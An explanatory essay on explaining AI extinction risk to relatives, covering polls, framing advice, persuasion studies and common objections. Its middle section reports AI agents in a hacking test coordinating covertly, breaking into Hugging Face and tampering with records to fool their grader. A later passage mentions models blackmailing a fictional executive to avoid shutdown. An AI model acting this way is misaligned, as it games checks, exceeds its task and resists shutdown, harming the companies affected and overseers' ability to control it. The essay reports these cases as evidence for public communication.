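# How to explain AI risk to friends and family

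## Why is AI risk hard to explain to people you know?

People who worry about AI risk use the phrase to mean the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of them find it hard to say this to a parent or an old friend without sounding strange. Since the early 2020s they have traded advice, mostly on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Some campaign groups later added their own guides. The advice covers private conversations and personal letters, where, unlike in public campaigning, the two people will still know each other afterwards.

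On the EA Forum, a computer science undergraduate described a failed attempt to explain AI risk to their mother. She had asked why the student wanted a PhD, and the student said it was to help others as much as possible. When she asked how a PhD would do that, the student answered, "maybe try to reduce existential risks". She stopped at the phrase. The student backed off a little, then said that AI would probably be very important and could solve many of the world's problems if its goals matched humanity's. If its goals were not good, the student guessed, "they could kill off humanity?" The mother said "Whoa!" and they changed the subject. The student asked the forum for articles and videos, and for a way to discuss career plans without seeming to have joined a "Doomsday cult".

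The mother asked the right questions, each time asking for the next step. But she had asked about a degree, and the student's answer assumed that a person can work on extinction for a living and that AI has something to do with it, both of which were new to her. The student also used the term "existential risk" without explaining it. It means a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, but someone hearing it for the first time could think it referred to a mood or a school of philosophy. The student then made the most extreme claim before giving any reason to believe it. If anything, the hedging made things worse, because a parent who hears "Maybe it wouldn't be that bad" within a few lines of the end of humanity cannot tell how worried her child is.

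Writers on LessWrong call the underlying difficulty "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion. The distance is short among people who have read the same books, so a speaker can skip most of the argument without noticing. With a relative it may be five or six steps, and a speaker who is used to skipping them will tend to start with the conclusion.

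### The worry in plain words

Without its vocabulary, the argument has four steps.

1. AI may become more capable than people. The usual word for the far end of this is superintelligence, meaning AI that is much more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task.
2. Developers train an AI's goals into it and do not write them by hand. They adjust a very large set of numbers, over and over, until the system's behaviour scores well. No line in the program tells it to be honest.
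3. Nobody can yet guarantee which goals come out of that process. An AI may behave well in training and still pursue something its makers or users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment.
4. A more capable system with other goals could be hard to stop. It would not need to hate anyone. People who wanted to switch it off or change it would simply be in the way of whatever it was doing.

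The second step describes how companies build these systems today. Experts disagree about the other three, and so about how likely a catastrophe is. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing for work on the methods behind modern AI, has dismissed the extinction scenario for years. Others give high numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a news article from September 2026, lists Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the same award and later won a Nobel Prize, at 10% to 20% for human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger's has a deadline and Amodei's bad outcome could fall well short of extinction.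 They are also personal judgements about something that has never happened, so there is no record to check them against.

Sensible people can reach very different estimates of AI risk because their differences over each step multiply. Suppose a catastrophe needs three things: very capable AI arrives, its goals come out wrong, and people fail to stop it. Someone who gives each of these a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it have happened, gets a total of about 34%. Someone who gives each a 30% chance gets just under 3%. Neither has made a mistake in logic, and a listener who doubts only one step may still reject most of the conclusion.

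People also disagree about timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI of a given power will arrive. The argument will sound interesting but not urgent to someone who accepts all four steps but thinks they won't matter until their great-grandchildren's lifetime.

### Plenty to read, little to say

People who know the argument for AI risk can still find it hard to make in conversation. Marcel2 (2022) described this problem in *How/When Should One Introduce AI Risk Arguments*, posted to the EA Forum in August 2022. Marcel2 knew of good videos and essays but no good guide to raising the subject in person, and felt that past talks with friends and co-workers had been "half-baked". The claim was so far from what most people considered a respectable opinion that Marcel2 found it hard to bring up without seeming obsessive. Marcel2 asked for the shortest chain of points from "what is AI" to a real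 chance of existential risk this century, and for examples or analogies that would at least leave people willing to consider it.

Most people replied by suggesting further reading. One person recommended a long report on power-seeking AI, but said it was probably too long for a newcomer and that its format, a list of propositions with probabilities attached, might put many people off. Others suggested an introductory essay and the YouTube channel of Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. The student had received much the same kind of replies, although one person suggested telling family that the work concerned safe and fair AI. A link can be useful, but the listener has to go through the material later and alone, and it doesn't help answer a mother who has just asked what happens if the goals are bad.

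Tyler Harris, commenting under Marcel2's question, came closer to explaining why those thirty seconds go badly. Harris had read *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, partly to find a concrete account of how AI could end humanity, and found little. This puzzled Harris, because Ord rated AI as by far the greatest risk in the book. Anyone can imagine an asteroid, a pandemic or a nuclear war without being told how it might happen. With AI, listeners either have no such picture or have the one from the *Terminator* films, which in Harris's experience makes people more dismissive.

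This seems to me-free observers the most useful remark in either thread.

 Put more simply, it is the most useful one there, because it identifies something a speaker can supply.

The subject's reputation also makes AI risk hard to explain. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI, lists many such obstacles in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. Films have taught audiences to expect evil machines and a last-minute human victory. Writing about AI risk can be hard for outsiders to follow, and its authors' intensity makes it easy to dismiss the concern as a cult or industry hype. PauseAI attributes much of the disbelief to fear and denial, but that explanation is a little too convenient for a campaign group. Many failed prophecies are a fair reason to start out doubtful,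 and a listener who cannot check the technical argument has little else to go on.

### What the listener has heard since

The page also opens with the claim that most people first react to the topic with ridicule, denial and disbelief. That may have been accurate once, but it doesn't fit well with what Americans now tell pollsters.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of US adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022, the year of Marcel2's question, to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and that 67% had used it at least a few times in the past month, so a speaker rarely has to begin by explaining what AI is.

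The extinction argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, by Axios's count. Hubinger then publicly backed Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. By late November, NPR had aired *How to talk AI around the Thanksgiving table* (Roose and Newton, 2026), which discussed how to keep family conversations about AI productive and factual.

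The main poll from that autumn is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It found 38% of Americans very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's total of 73% can't be compared directly with that figure because its question is looser, since something can "potentially threaten" survival without ending it. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because people can use it to mean that the event is likely or that it would be terrible.

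The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a mid-September *Politico* survey of 2,064 US adults, in which 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Some relatives are therefore already more pessimistic than the person explaining the risk to them.

They may have a different danger in mind, though. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans do worry about the second when asked about it alone, but they often think of work first. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in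 rural Minnesota, who can already see self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Harris found that people lack such a vivid picture of extinction. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, so many people may have both concerns. Someone who hears a relative say "AI scares me" may therefore be wrong to assume that they agree about misalignment.

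People who agree that AI is dangerous may also not see it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In it, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters surveyed, did not rank AI that high. The survey predates the September news, so the ranking may have changed since.

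Politics is only a rough guide to who will be receptive. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. An earlier analysis by Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI, and its model accounted for just 8% of the variation between people. The partisan gap has probably grown since then. But many conservatives are still concerned, and a speaker will learn more by asking a relative what they think than by knowing how they vote.

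People who have heard the warning may also distrust whoever gave it. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the *Politico* survey, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Quoting Amodei to a sceptical relative may therefore reinforce their suspicion that the warnings are marketing.

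Probability estimates are also easy to misunderstand. Axios explains that when people in AI labs give a 10% chance of doom, they can mean that they are hugely uncertain about an unprecedented technology. But almost nobody outside a lab would accept those odds from a plane or a drug. Someone who says "ten per cent" over dinner to mean "I don't know, and that bothers me" may seem to be quoting a measured failure rate, and the natural reply is to ask why the people building AI haven't stopped.

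## How should you open the subject and put the case?

A probability is a poor way to open the conversation. Most guides recommend starting from something the listener already believes, but they disagree about which belief.

*How to discuss AI Risks*, from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, starts with shared values. Everyone wants new technology to work as intended, without cars that blow up or medicines that have surprise side effects. The Center presents AI safety as the same wish with much higher stakes. This is a safe way to begin because almost nobody will disagree. But a listener can agree that AI should be safe and assume that somebody is already seeing to it, as with cars, so the speaker still has to explain how AI is different. The Center does this in two sentences, saying that many experts think people will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than themselves, and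 that there is a good chance nobody will be able to control what those AIs do.

*Talking to friends and the public*, by the campaign group ControlAI, starts from whatever already worries the listener and offers comparisons for different worries, some better than others. Bridges and aircraft work with almost anyone, since people accept that engineers should test things that could kill them. The nuclear comparison is useful for explaining why safety has to come first, because engineers couldn't add a reactor's safety systems after switching it on. The climate comparison only works if the listener agrees that climate change is an existential threat, and with some relatives it will start a different argument. Facial recognition, which went from a convenience to a tool of mass surveillance, is about people misusing a machine, so it leads away from the worry that nobody will control the machine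 at all.

*Simpler explanations of AGI risk*, a conversation template posted to LessWrong, rests on one intuition, that something smarter than us may outsmart us. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) The template runs like this:

1. If people make something smarter than themselves, why wouldn't it take charge? By default it will treat us as we treated the species we wiped out by accident. Some listeners find this obvious, and the speaker can stop here.
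2. This AI will be less like a tool and more like a new species, with its own goals and the intelligence to pursue them.
3. Nobody knows how soon it will arrive. But GPT-4 already does very well in some exams, and it improves when extra code prompts it to check its reasoning, break problems into pieces and call on tools such as the calculating service WolframAlpha.
4. AI will replace jobs and keep getting smarter, and something smarter than us will end up doing whatever it wants. Shutting it in a box probably won't work.
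5. There is no good reason to expect it to be nice unless developers get far better at making it so, and nobody knows how.
6. We aren't doomed, but we need to work this out together, and quickly.

The third step is the most outdated, because a relative who uses a current chatbot won't be impressed that GPT-4, released in 2023, passed exams and could use a calculator. The second step is also outdated, because the template describes all AI up to that point as tools. A speaker can now point to AI agents, which companies use to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

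A bigger problem is the gap between the first step and the fifth. Being smarter explains why an AI would win a conflict with people, but not why there would be a conflict. Most listeners will ask why an AI would want to hurt anyone, and the template addresses that late. It would help to say early that developers train goals into an AI and can't yet check which goals it learned. The template is also worded more confidently than its author's own view of it, which is offered "with low certainty" and based on personal success. A listener who has heard Yann LeCun dismiss the worry entirely won't accept that nobody has a plan worth relying on.

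### Start with premises the listener accepts

A newcomer to effective altruism described on the EA Forum how the usual introductions to AI risk had failed. The newcomer first came across the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips, and "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself explosively fast. Both seemed so unrealistic that the newcomer dismissed AI risk without considering it. A blogger whose essay had later changed the newcomer's mind commented that an argument's premises have to be more plausible than its conclusion.

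An argument can persuade people when its premises are easier to believe than its conclusion. If the premises are harder to believe, the listener has no reason to change their mind and may well conclude that the speaker is gullible. Suppose a father thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will ever build the kind of nanotechnology in these stories, tiny machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. He can't give a story that depends on it more than a 5% chance, however good the rest is. The speaker may know of a dozen other routes to the same disaster, but the father has heard only one and will probably judge the whole idea by it.

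The blogger argued from premises that most people grant: computers are fast, they have enormous memories, and one could become better than people at planning. These premises are enough to make the risk worth discussing, and the speaker can leave its size and timing for later.

Jargon breaks the same rule, since nobody can judge a premise they don't understand. The Center for AI Safety suggests replacements for jargon in its longer guide and in a shorter one, *How to Talk About AI Safety*.

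| Insider's term | Plain version |
|---|---|
| existential risk, x-risk | human extinction, or worst-case outcomes |
| AI alignment | keeping AIs under human control |
| artificial superintelligence | very advanced AI |

"Worst-case outcomes" is the weakest of these, because it could mean a bad recession. Short, easy words can still make a baffling sentence. One summary of the argument, written for the public, compared an orangutan using a stick "to control juice" with humans controlling the orangutan. A reader on the EA Forum rewrote it with chimpanzees: they are stronger and more agile than people, but people are more intelligent, so people can destroy their habitat or put them in zoos. Are chimpanzees better off because a more intelligent species exists?

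### How much of the story to tell

At some point the listener will ask how AI could actually kill everyone. One LessWrong writer judges answers by a "mom test", which is whether the writer's mother would believe them. The more conventional the method, the better it does on this test. Bioweapons fail because a mother who knows nothing about engineered diseases now has two unfamiliar things to accept. Boiling oceans also fail, as does an AI that can talk anyone into anything, because she is sure that she wouldn't do what it told her.

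A commenter thought that dropping bioweapons from the argument gave up too much, because people really are vulnerable to them. Diseases have killed huge numbers of people throughout history, and UK civil servants took the threat seriously when the commenter raised it with them in 2023. On persuasion, the commenter suggested asking the mother about a political faction she can't stand, since its supporters somehow came to believe what they do, and an AI wouldn't need to fool everybody. The writer replied that these points might be right but still wouldn't convince her.

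Much of this disagreement is about audience. An official whose job includes thinking about threats can take in two at once, but a mother who asked about a degree probably can't, unless she has a relevant background such as nursing. Listeners also try to solve the specific problems you describe. Someone who hears about engineered viruses may suggest guarding laboratories better, and the next ten minutes go on laboratories. It seems best to leave bioweapons out of the first answer and to discuss them honestly if the listener asks.

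Another LessWrong commenter suggested building the story around human greed and fear. In this story, companies and armies put AI in charge of more and more because they fear being left behind. It requires no new technology other than AI, and it gives the listener the picture that Tyler Harris found missing from *The Precipice*.

The critic of the mom test also suggested asking whether the listener has ever played a game against someone who outclassed them. Most people have, at chess, tennis or football, and they remember that they couldn't have predicted how they would lose. The question helps with listeners who want to know exactly how an AI would beat us before they will believe in the danger. It doesn't explain why an AI would be playing against us, so the speaker still has to explain the AI's goals.

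### The genie, and something that happened

Many people use a genie to explain AI goals. *How I'm telling my friends about AI Safety*, a draft Facebook post shared on LessWrong, instead uses the monkey's paw, a relic that grants wishes with terrible consequences. In one example, a man wishes for a million dollars and gets it as a settlement after a drunk driver paralyses him. In another, someone wishes that people would smile more, and a virus freezes every face in a grin. The post describes AI as a wish-granting program that does exactly what people ask without ever knowing what they mean.

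A commenter called the genie analogy "an old, bad argument", because understanding what people mean is part of general intelligence. That objection is hard to answer with the analogy alone, because anyone who has got a sensible chatbot reply to a sloppy question has seen that AI can work out what they meant.

The post's author answered that an AI might know what people meant and not care, but doubted that this distinction would help a non-technical reader. It isn't difficult to illustrate, though. A call-centre worker whose bonus depends on how many calls they take knows that callers want help, and may hang up early anyway. The distinction shows that an AI's good understanding doesn't guarantee good behaviour. It doesn't settle whether AI would be misaligned by default, and the commenter remained unpersuaded that it would be.

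A speaker can use a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test in which each agent had to break into a particular piece of software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. They managed to run their own commands on its servers.

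Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and were looking for a way to fool the program that marked the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. The genie story doesn't fit this behaviour, because a genie doesn't know that it is doing the wrong thing.

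The case is easy to overstate. A sceptical relative will point out that OpenAI had asked these agents to hack something, although it hadn't asked them to hack a real company. The agents tampered with their records to trick the automated marker, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign in the reasoning they read that the agents did so to deceive people. The investigators had six days, relied heavily on AI to read the evidence, and worked within a scope that OpenAI had agreed to. The attack ended when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. So the incident is good evidence that AI can pursue something its makers didn't intend, but much weaker evidence that people couldn't stop a more capable AI.

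The wording matters too, because a word like "swarm" will make many listeners think of the *Terminator* films again. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as forming a "swarm" and sacrificing their own. In fact, some agents risked failing their own test by running experiments to get information for the others.

There is some evidence that the Hugging Face story persuades people. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced the liberals fairly well but not the conservatives. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face story,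 and participants stopped treating future risks as implausible scaremongering. Most of them hadn't heard of the incident. The firm calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figure, and it also changed other parts of the script. Still, the result counts against ControlAI's advice to rely on quotations from AI company chiefs, at least with conservative relatives.

### What the experiments have found

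Researchers have also tested written arguments. Reading about AI risk does seem to change people's views, but it's much less clear by how much, or which argument works best.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on severe dangers from AI and questioned them before and after. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change, were about 147,000 for effect on society and 37 for safety testing. They make it very likely that views shifted, but don't show by how much. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to AI risk.

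The other 718 participants read neutral explainers, some of which described AI in human-like terms, and the wording made little difference. Saying that an AI "thinks" probably won't change anyone's mind, but careful wording is still worthwhile for accuracy.

The largest study is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three experiments, a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. According to a review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. So you needn't fear that talking about extinction will make your sister worry less about AI's effect on her job.

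She may still care more about the job. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last. But the researchers were looking for messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, and a message can be believable without doing that. They also ran the test in October 2025, before the Hugging Face attack.

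Noah Wilson compared four short texts about AI risk in a pilot study with 100 Americans, some of them friends and family. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, but there was no control group, and some may have said this partly to please the researcher. A story about gradually losing control scored highest (1.88 on the study's scale of increased concern), and a text about AI taking goals literally, like a genie, scored lowest (1.24). The differences between the four texts could easily be chance (p = 0.179).

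An informal poll of about 570 people in 2024 gave similar results. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. One likely reason is that the appeal gave the experts' estimate of the danger as around 5%, and many participants had started with a higher one. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The pollsters also included a dummy argument, that AI would contribute a lot to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, so it may not mean much when someone tells you your argument is a good one.

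These studies test text, but in a conversation a relative will reply with counterarguments. That could matter, judging by an early round of the informal poll in which the pollsters printed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them.

One study of live discussion, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The talk included a two-sided conversation and questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70% after the event. But people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of friends and family, and many of them may have arrived worried.

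### The student and the mother again

The student in the first section began with "existential risks" and brought up the end of humanity a moment later. Here is an invented version of the same talk that uses the plain words and the real case.

The mother asks why the student wants a PhD. "I want to work on keeping AI under human control," the student says. She asks whether the companies don't do that already. "They try. But in July OpenAI was testing some AI systems on hacking exercises, and hundreds of them got together and broke into another company's computers to find out how to cheat on the test."

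"Somebody must have told them to."

"Somebody told them to hack a practice target, but they attacked a real company, and their own notes show they knew it wasn't part of the job. It bothers me that they understood what people wanted and did something else."

She says it sounds bad, but hardly like the end of the world. You could answer, "No, it wasn't, and the company shut them out. But these systems keep getting more capable, and nobody can yet guarantee what they'll be trying to do. If one were much better than us at planning, I'm not sure we could stop it. At worst, I think it could kill everyone. Some experts think that's nonsense, and I can't tell you how likely it is."

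The mother thinks about this for a moment. Then she asks what the student would actually do all day.

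## How do you answer objections, or sympathy without agreement?

The mother in that version mostly asks questions, but real relatives also object. People on LessWrong and the EA Forum report hearing the same few objections in their conversations. Most of these have a standard short answer, and a thoughtful sceptic has a reply to each answer.

### Six common objections

The first objection is often that AI risk "sounds like science fiction". Mike, in *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, answers that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all expected human-level AI at some point between 2026 and 2030. That answer relies on people most Americans distrust. The attack on Hugging Face is a better answer because it has already happened, though a sceptic can fairly say that breaking into one company is far from ending humanity.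 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, cites this year's International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The speaker should admit that loss of control is a forecast. Pressing that forecast too hard can also backfire, because, as the security researcher Nicholas Carlini writes in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, many reasonable researchers find the doom argument so much like dystopian fiction that they dismiss nearer dangers too.

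Some AI experts share the view that "we can just switch it off." *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Mike replies with a laboratory test in which most AI models blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. A sceptic will point out that the researchers wrote the executive's affair into the emails for the AI to find. Mike's other reply is better because it doesn't assume that the AI schemes. He says society may come to depend on AI until switching it off is like switching off the internet. But people would only have to switch off the faulty system, just as regulators can ground one type of aircraft and leave the rest flying. That works if people notice the fault in time and the system hasn't copied itself somewhere else, and it is more useful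 to discuss those conditions than whether off switches exist.

Some friends expect a more intelligent being to be more moral. The usual answer is the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In conversation it's enough to say that clever people can be cruel. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a stronger objection, that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. It can mean skill at reaching whatever goals you have, or general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to question those goals. Perhaps an AI clever enough to take over would also be clever enough to reconsider its goals. The statistician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument for AI risk survives the distinction.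 An AI could question a goal and still keep it, just as many people have thought hard about eating meat and still eat it.

A related objection is that human intelligence is unique, sometimes for spiritual reasons. But brains are physical systems that evolved in small steps, so nothing obvious stops people from building something as capable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, written in March 2026, cited AI good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad and to contribute new results in theoretical physics, and the list has grown since. These examples are strong evidence against the claim that a machine could never do such things. They don't address a listener's belief that people have souls, but the speaker doesn't need to dispute that belief, since chess programs already beat people without, as far as anyone knows, having souls.

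One writer on LessWrong explained misaligned AI to their father, who concluded that it was risky to give powerful tools to people with different values from his, "but that's not existential". He thought the danger was bad people using AI. It helped when the writer explained that the AI's own goals could be the problem even if nobody was malicious, and compared this to people building a highway over an anthill without hating the ants.

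A better-informed father could accept the anthill comparison and still doubt that AI would kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, makes that case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team asked whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. They concluded that firing every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors, and that a disease which killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Engineered diseases or extremely powerful greenhouse gases could cause extinction. But the AI would need to aim for that, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed.

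Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer a similar doubt in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when a doctor might just save them. The comparison only works on someone who already agrees that AI is deadly. It seems better to concede Vermeer's point, since Vermeer's team set aside anything short of extinction, including the collapse of society. A father who hears "You may be right that some people would survive" still has to decide how he feels about the people who wouldn't.

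"What about China?" is the hardest of the six to answer briefly. A common reply is that a country gains nothing by being first to build an AI that nobody can control, so rivals have a reason to make a deal. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether such a deal could hold. One predicted that both countries would sign a treaty limiting large data centres and then build hidden ones. Another thought it would be hard to hide them from each other's secret services, even before inspectors arrived. The first commenter's stronger point was that some advances in AI come from methods that companies keep secret, which inspectors can't count. Axios also reports that some powerful models are already free to download.

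AI could be dangerous even if all of this is true. The question about China concerns whether anyone can prevent a catastrophe, so it's worth asking the relative whether they now accept that one could happen.

### Find out what the listener is missing

A LessWrong writer who claims to be good at these conversations recommends starting with the listener instead of the argument. That means assuming the other person is smart, trying to work out which fact or inference they lack, and revising that guess as you listen closely. The writer suggests pausing if you notice that you are repeating yourself, because the conversation may be going in circles. The writer also recommends answering the question the person asked, not a related one you would rather discuss, and insists on honesty, so someone who doesn't understand the technical argument and is worried because experts are worried should say so.

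The method worked in the anthill conversation, where the father's summary revealed the one thing he had missed and his child supplied it. But the writer offers no evidence beyond personal experience, and the method depends on assuming that a smart person who disagrees must be missing something. This is kinder than assuming they are stupid or in denial, but it isn't always true.

Another LessWrong commenter discussed AI risk with an open-minded philosophy professor who had many doubts. The commenter could answer most of them, but each answer took a long discussion, and they never settled his doubt about moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. The professor gave the commenter a book defending that view. He ended up taking AI risk somewhat seriously without being very concerned, partly because students and colleagues had spent years trying to convince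 him of strange things.

It's hard to say what fact the professor was missing. He may be wrong about moral realism, but philosophers who know all the arguments disagree about it. The commenter later realised they could have avoided the topic, since an AI could be mistaken about morality, or unmoved by it, even if moral facts exist. Someone else in the thread had suggested that most people who deny any risk have an irrational motive. After hearing about the professor, this person decided that "incompetence-at-reasoning" must be more common than they had thought. A speaker who is sure the listener is missing a fact can easily start to blame the listener's reasoning when no such fact turns up.

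Surveys of experts give the assumption some support. In Field's sample, the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. About 63% of the whole sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Yet when Field gave participants a short reading, their views barely changed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and specialists worked together on their disagreement, with much more time and information than a family conversation allows. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither group moved far towards the other.

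People can also agree on the facts and disagree about what follows from them. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates from the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the disagreements into those about definitions, facts, causes and morals. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher says it is often unclear whether colleagues who dismiss AI risk think it is negligible or think people should ignore it anyway. An uncle may accept a 1% chance of catastrophe but feel that life is full of 1% chances. More facts about AI won't help him. It's useful to ask him whether he thinks a catastrophe won't happen or sees no point in worrying about it.

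### Leave room for the listener to disagree

Several people who give advice on this warn against arguing at all. A commenter on *Munk AI debate*, a LessWrong post about a public debate on AI risk, called debates "a terrible way to arrive at the truth" because they make people defend a side, and added that many ordinary conversations turn into debates. Another writer suggests discussing the assumptions behind the worry, sharing the emotions that drive you rather than the logic, and being willing to change your mind.

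Someone else recommends asking questions that get the listener to think the situation through for themselves. A critic objected that this is still persuasion, and that a rational listener should notice and be just as suspicious. The critic is right if the speaker already knows which answer each question must produce. The uncle's question is different because the speaker learns something from either answer.

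There is also a psychological reason not to push for agreement on the spot. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) draws on research suggesting that people resist persuasion because giving in means admitting a mistake and because they dislike feeling manipulated. Parents could find it even harder to give in to their own son, particularly if he looks pleased to have won. If he drops the subject, they can come back to it later without having lost an argument.

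### When a friend is kind but unconvinced

Häggström, who teaches at Chalmers University of Technology, has described another way for these conversations to fail. A friend asks what he has been doing lately. He works on AI risk and refuses to make the outlook sound better than he thinks it is, so his answer is dark. The friend becomes kinder as the answer gets darker. Häggström gets annoyed because the friend, who doesn't think AI is dangerous, is trying to help with his state of mind rather than with AI, and then he feels bad about being annoyed.

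He has tried three responses. Changing the subject is the smoothest, but he thinks AI risk is too important to drop for the sake of comfort. He has also ignored the sympathy and talked about what people could do to reduce the risk. Friends who don't believe in the risk then ask about China, Donald Trump and market forces. He considers these questions fair, but they are so hard that a fairly clever friend playing devil's advocate will usually win the argument. The friend may then conclude that he has no plan and is wasting everyone's time.

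His third response was to tell friends that he was talking about the world while they were talking about his mind. He would add that everyone is in the same boat, so they had as much reason as he did to look for a solution. At least one of these conversations went badly. A commenter explained that this might happen because the friends don't believe there is a boat, so anyone who says this is demanding their agreement without giving them a reason to agree.

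Häggström replied that he would much rather discuss whether the risk is real. When a friend accepts it only for the sake of argument, he finds that they can hardly avoid sounding condescending. He doesn't blame them, because he thinks he would sound the same if a religious friend feared that a sibling would burn in hell for a same-sex relationship and asked him for advice on that basis.

His earlier tip about policy questions was not to get sidetracked by them. Even if every proposed treaty would fail, AI could still be dangerous, just as a tumour can be dangerous when the treatment might not work. But a friend who asks about China may want to know, and refusing to answer would look evasive. A speaker can say, "I don't know how we'd get China to agree. Do you think the danger is real, though?"

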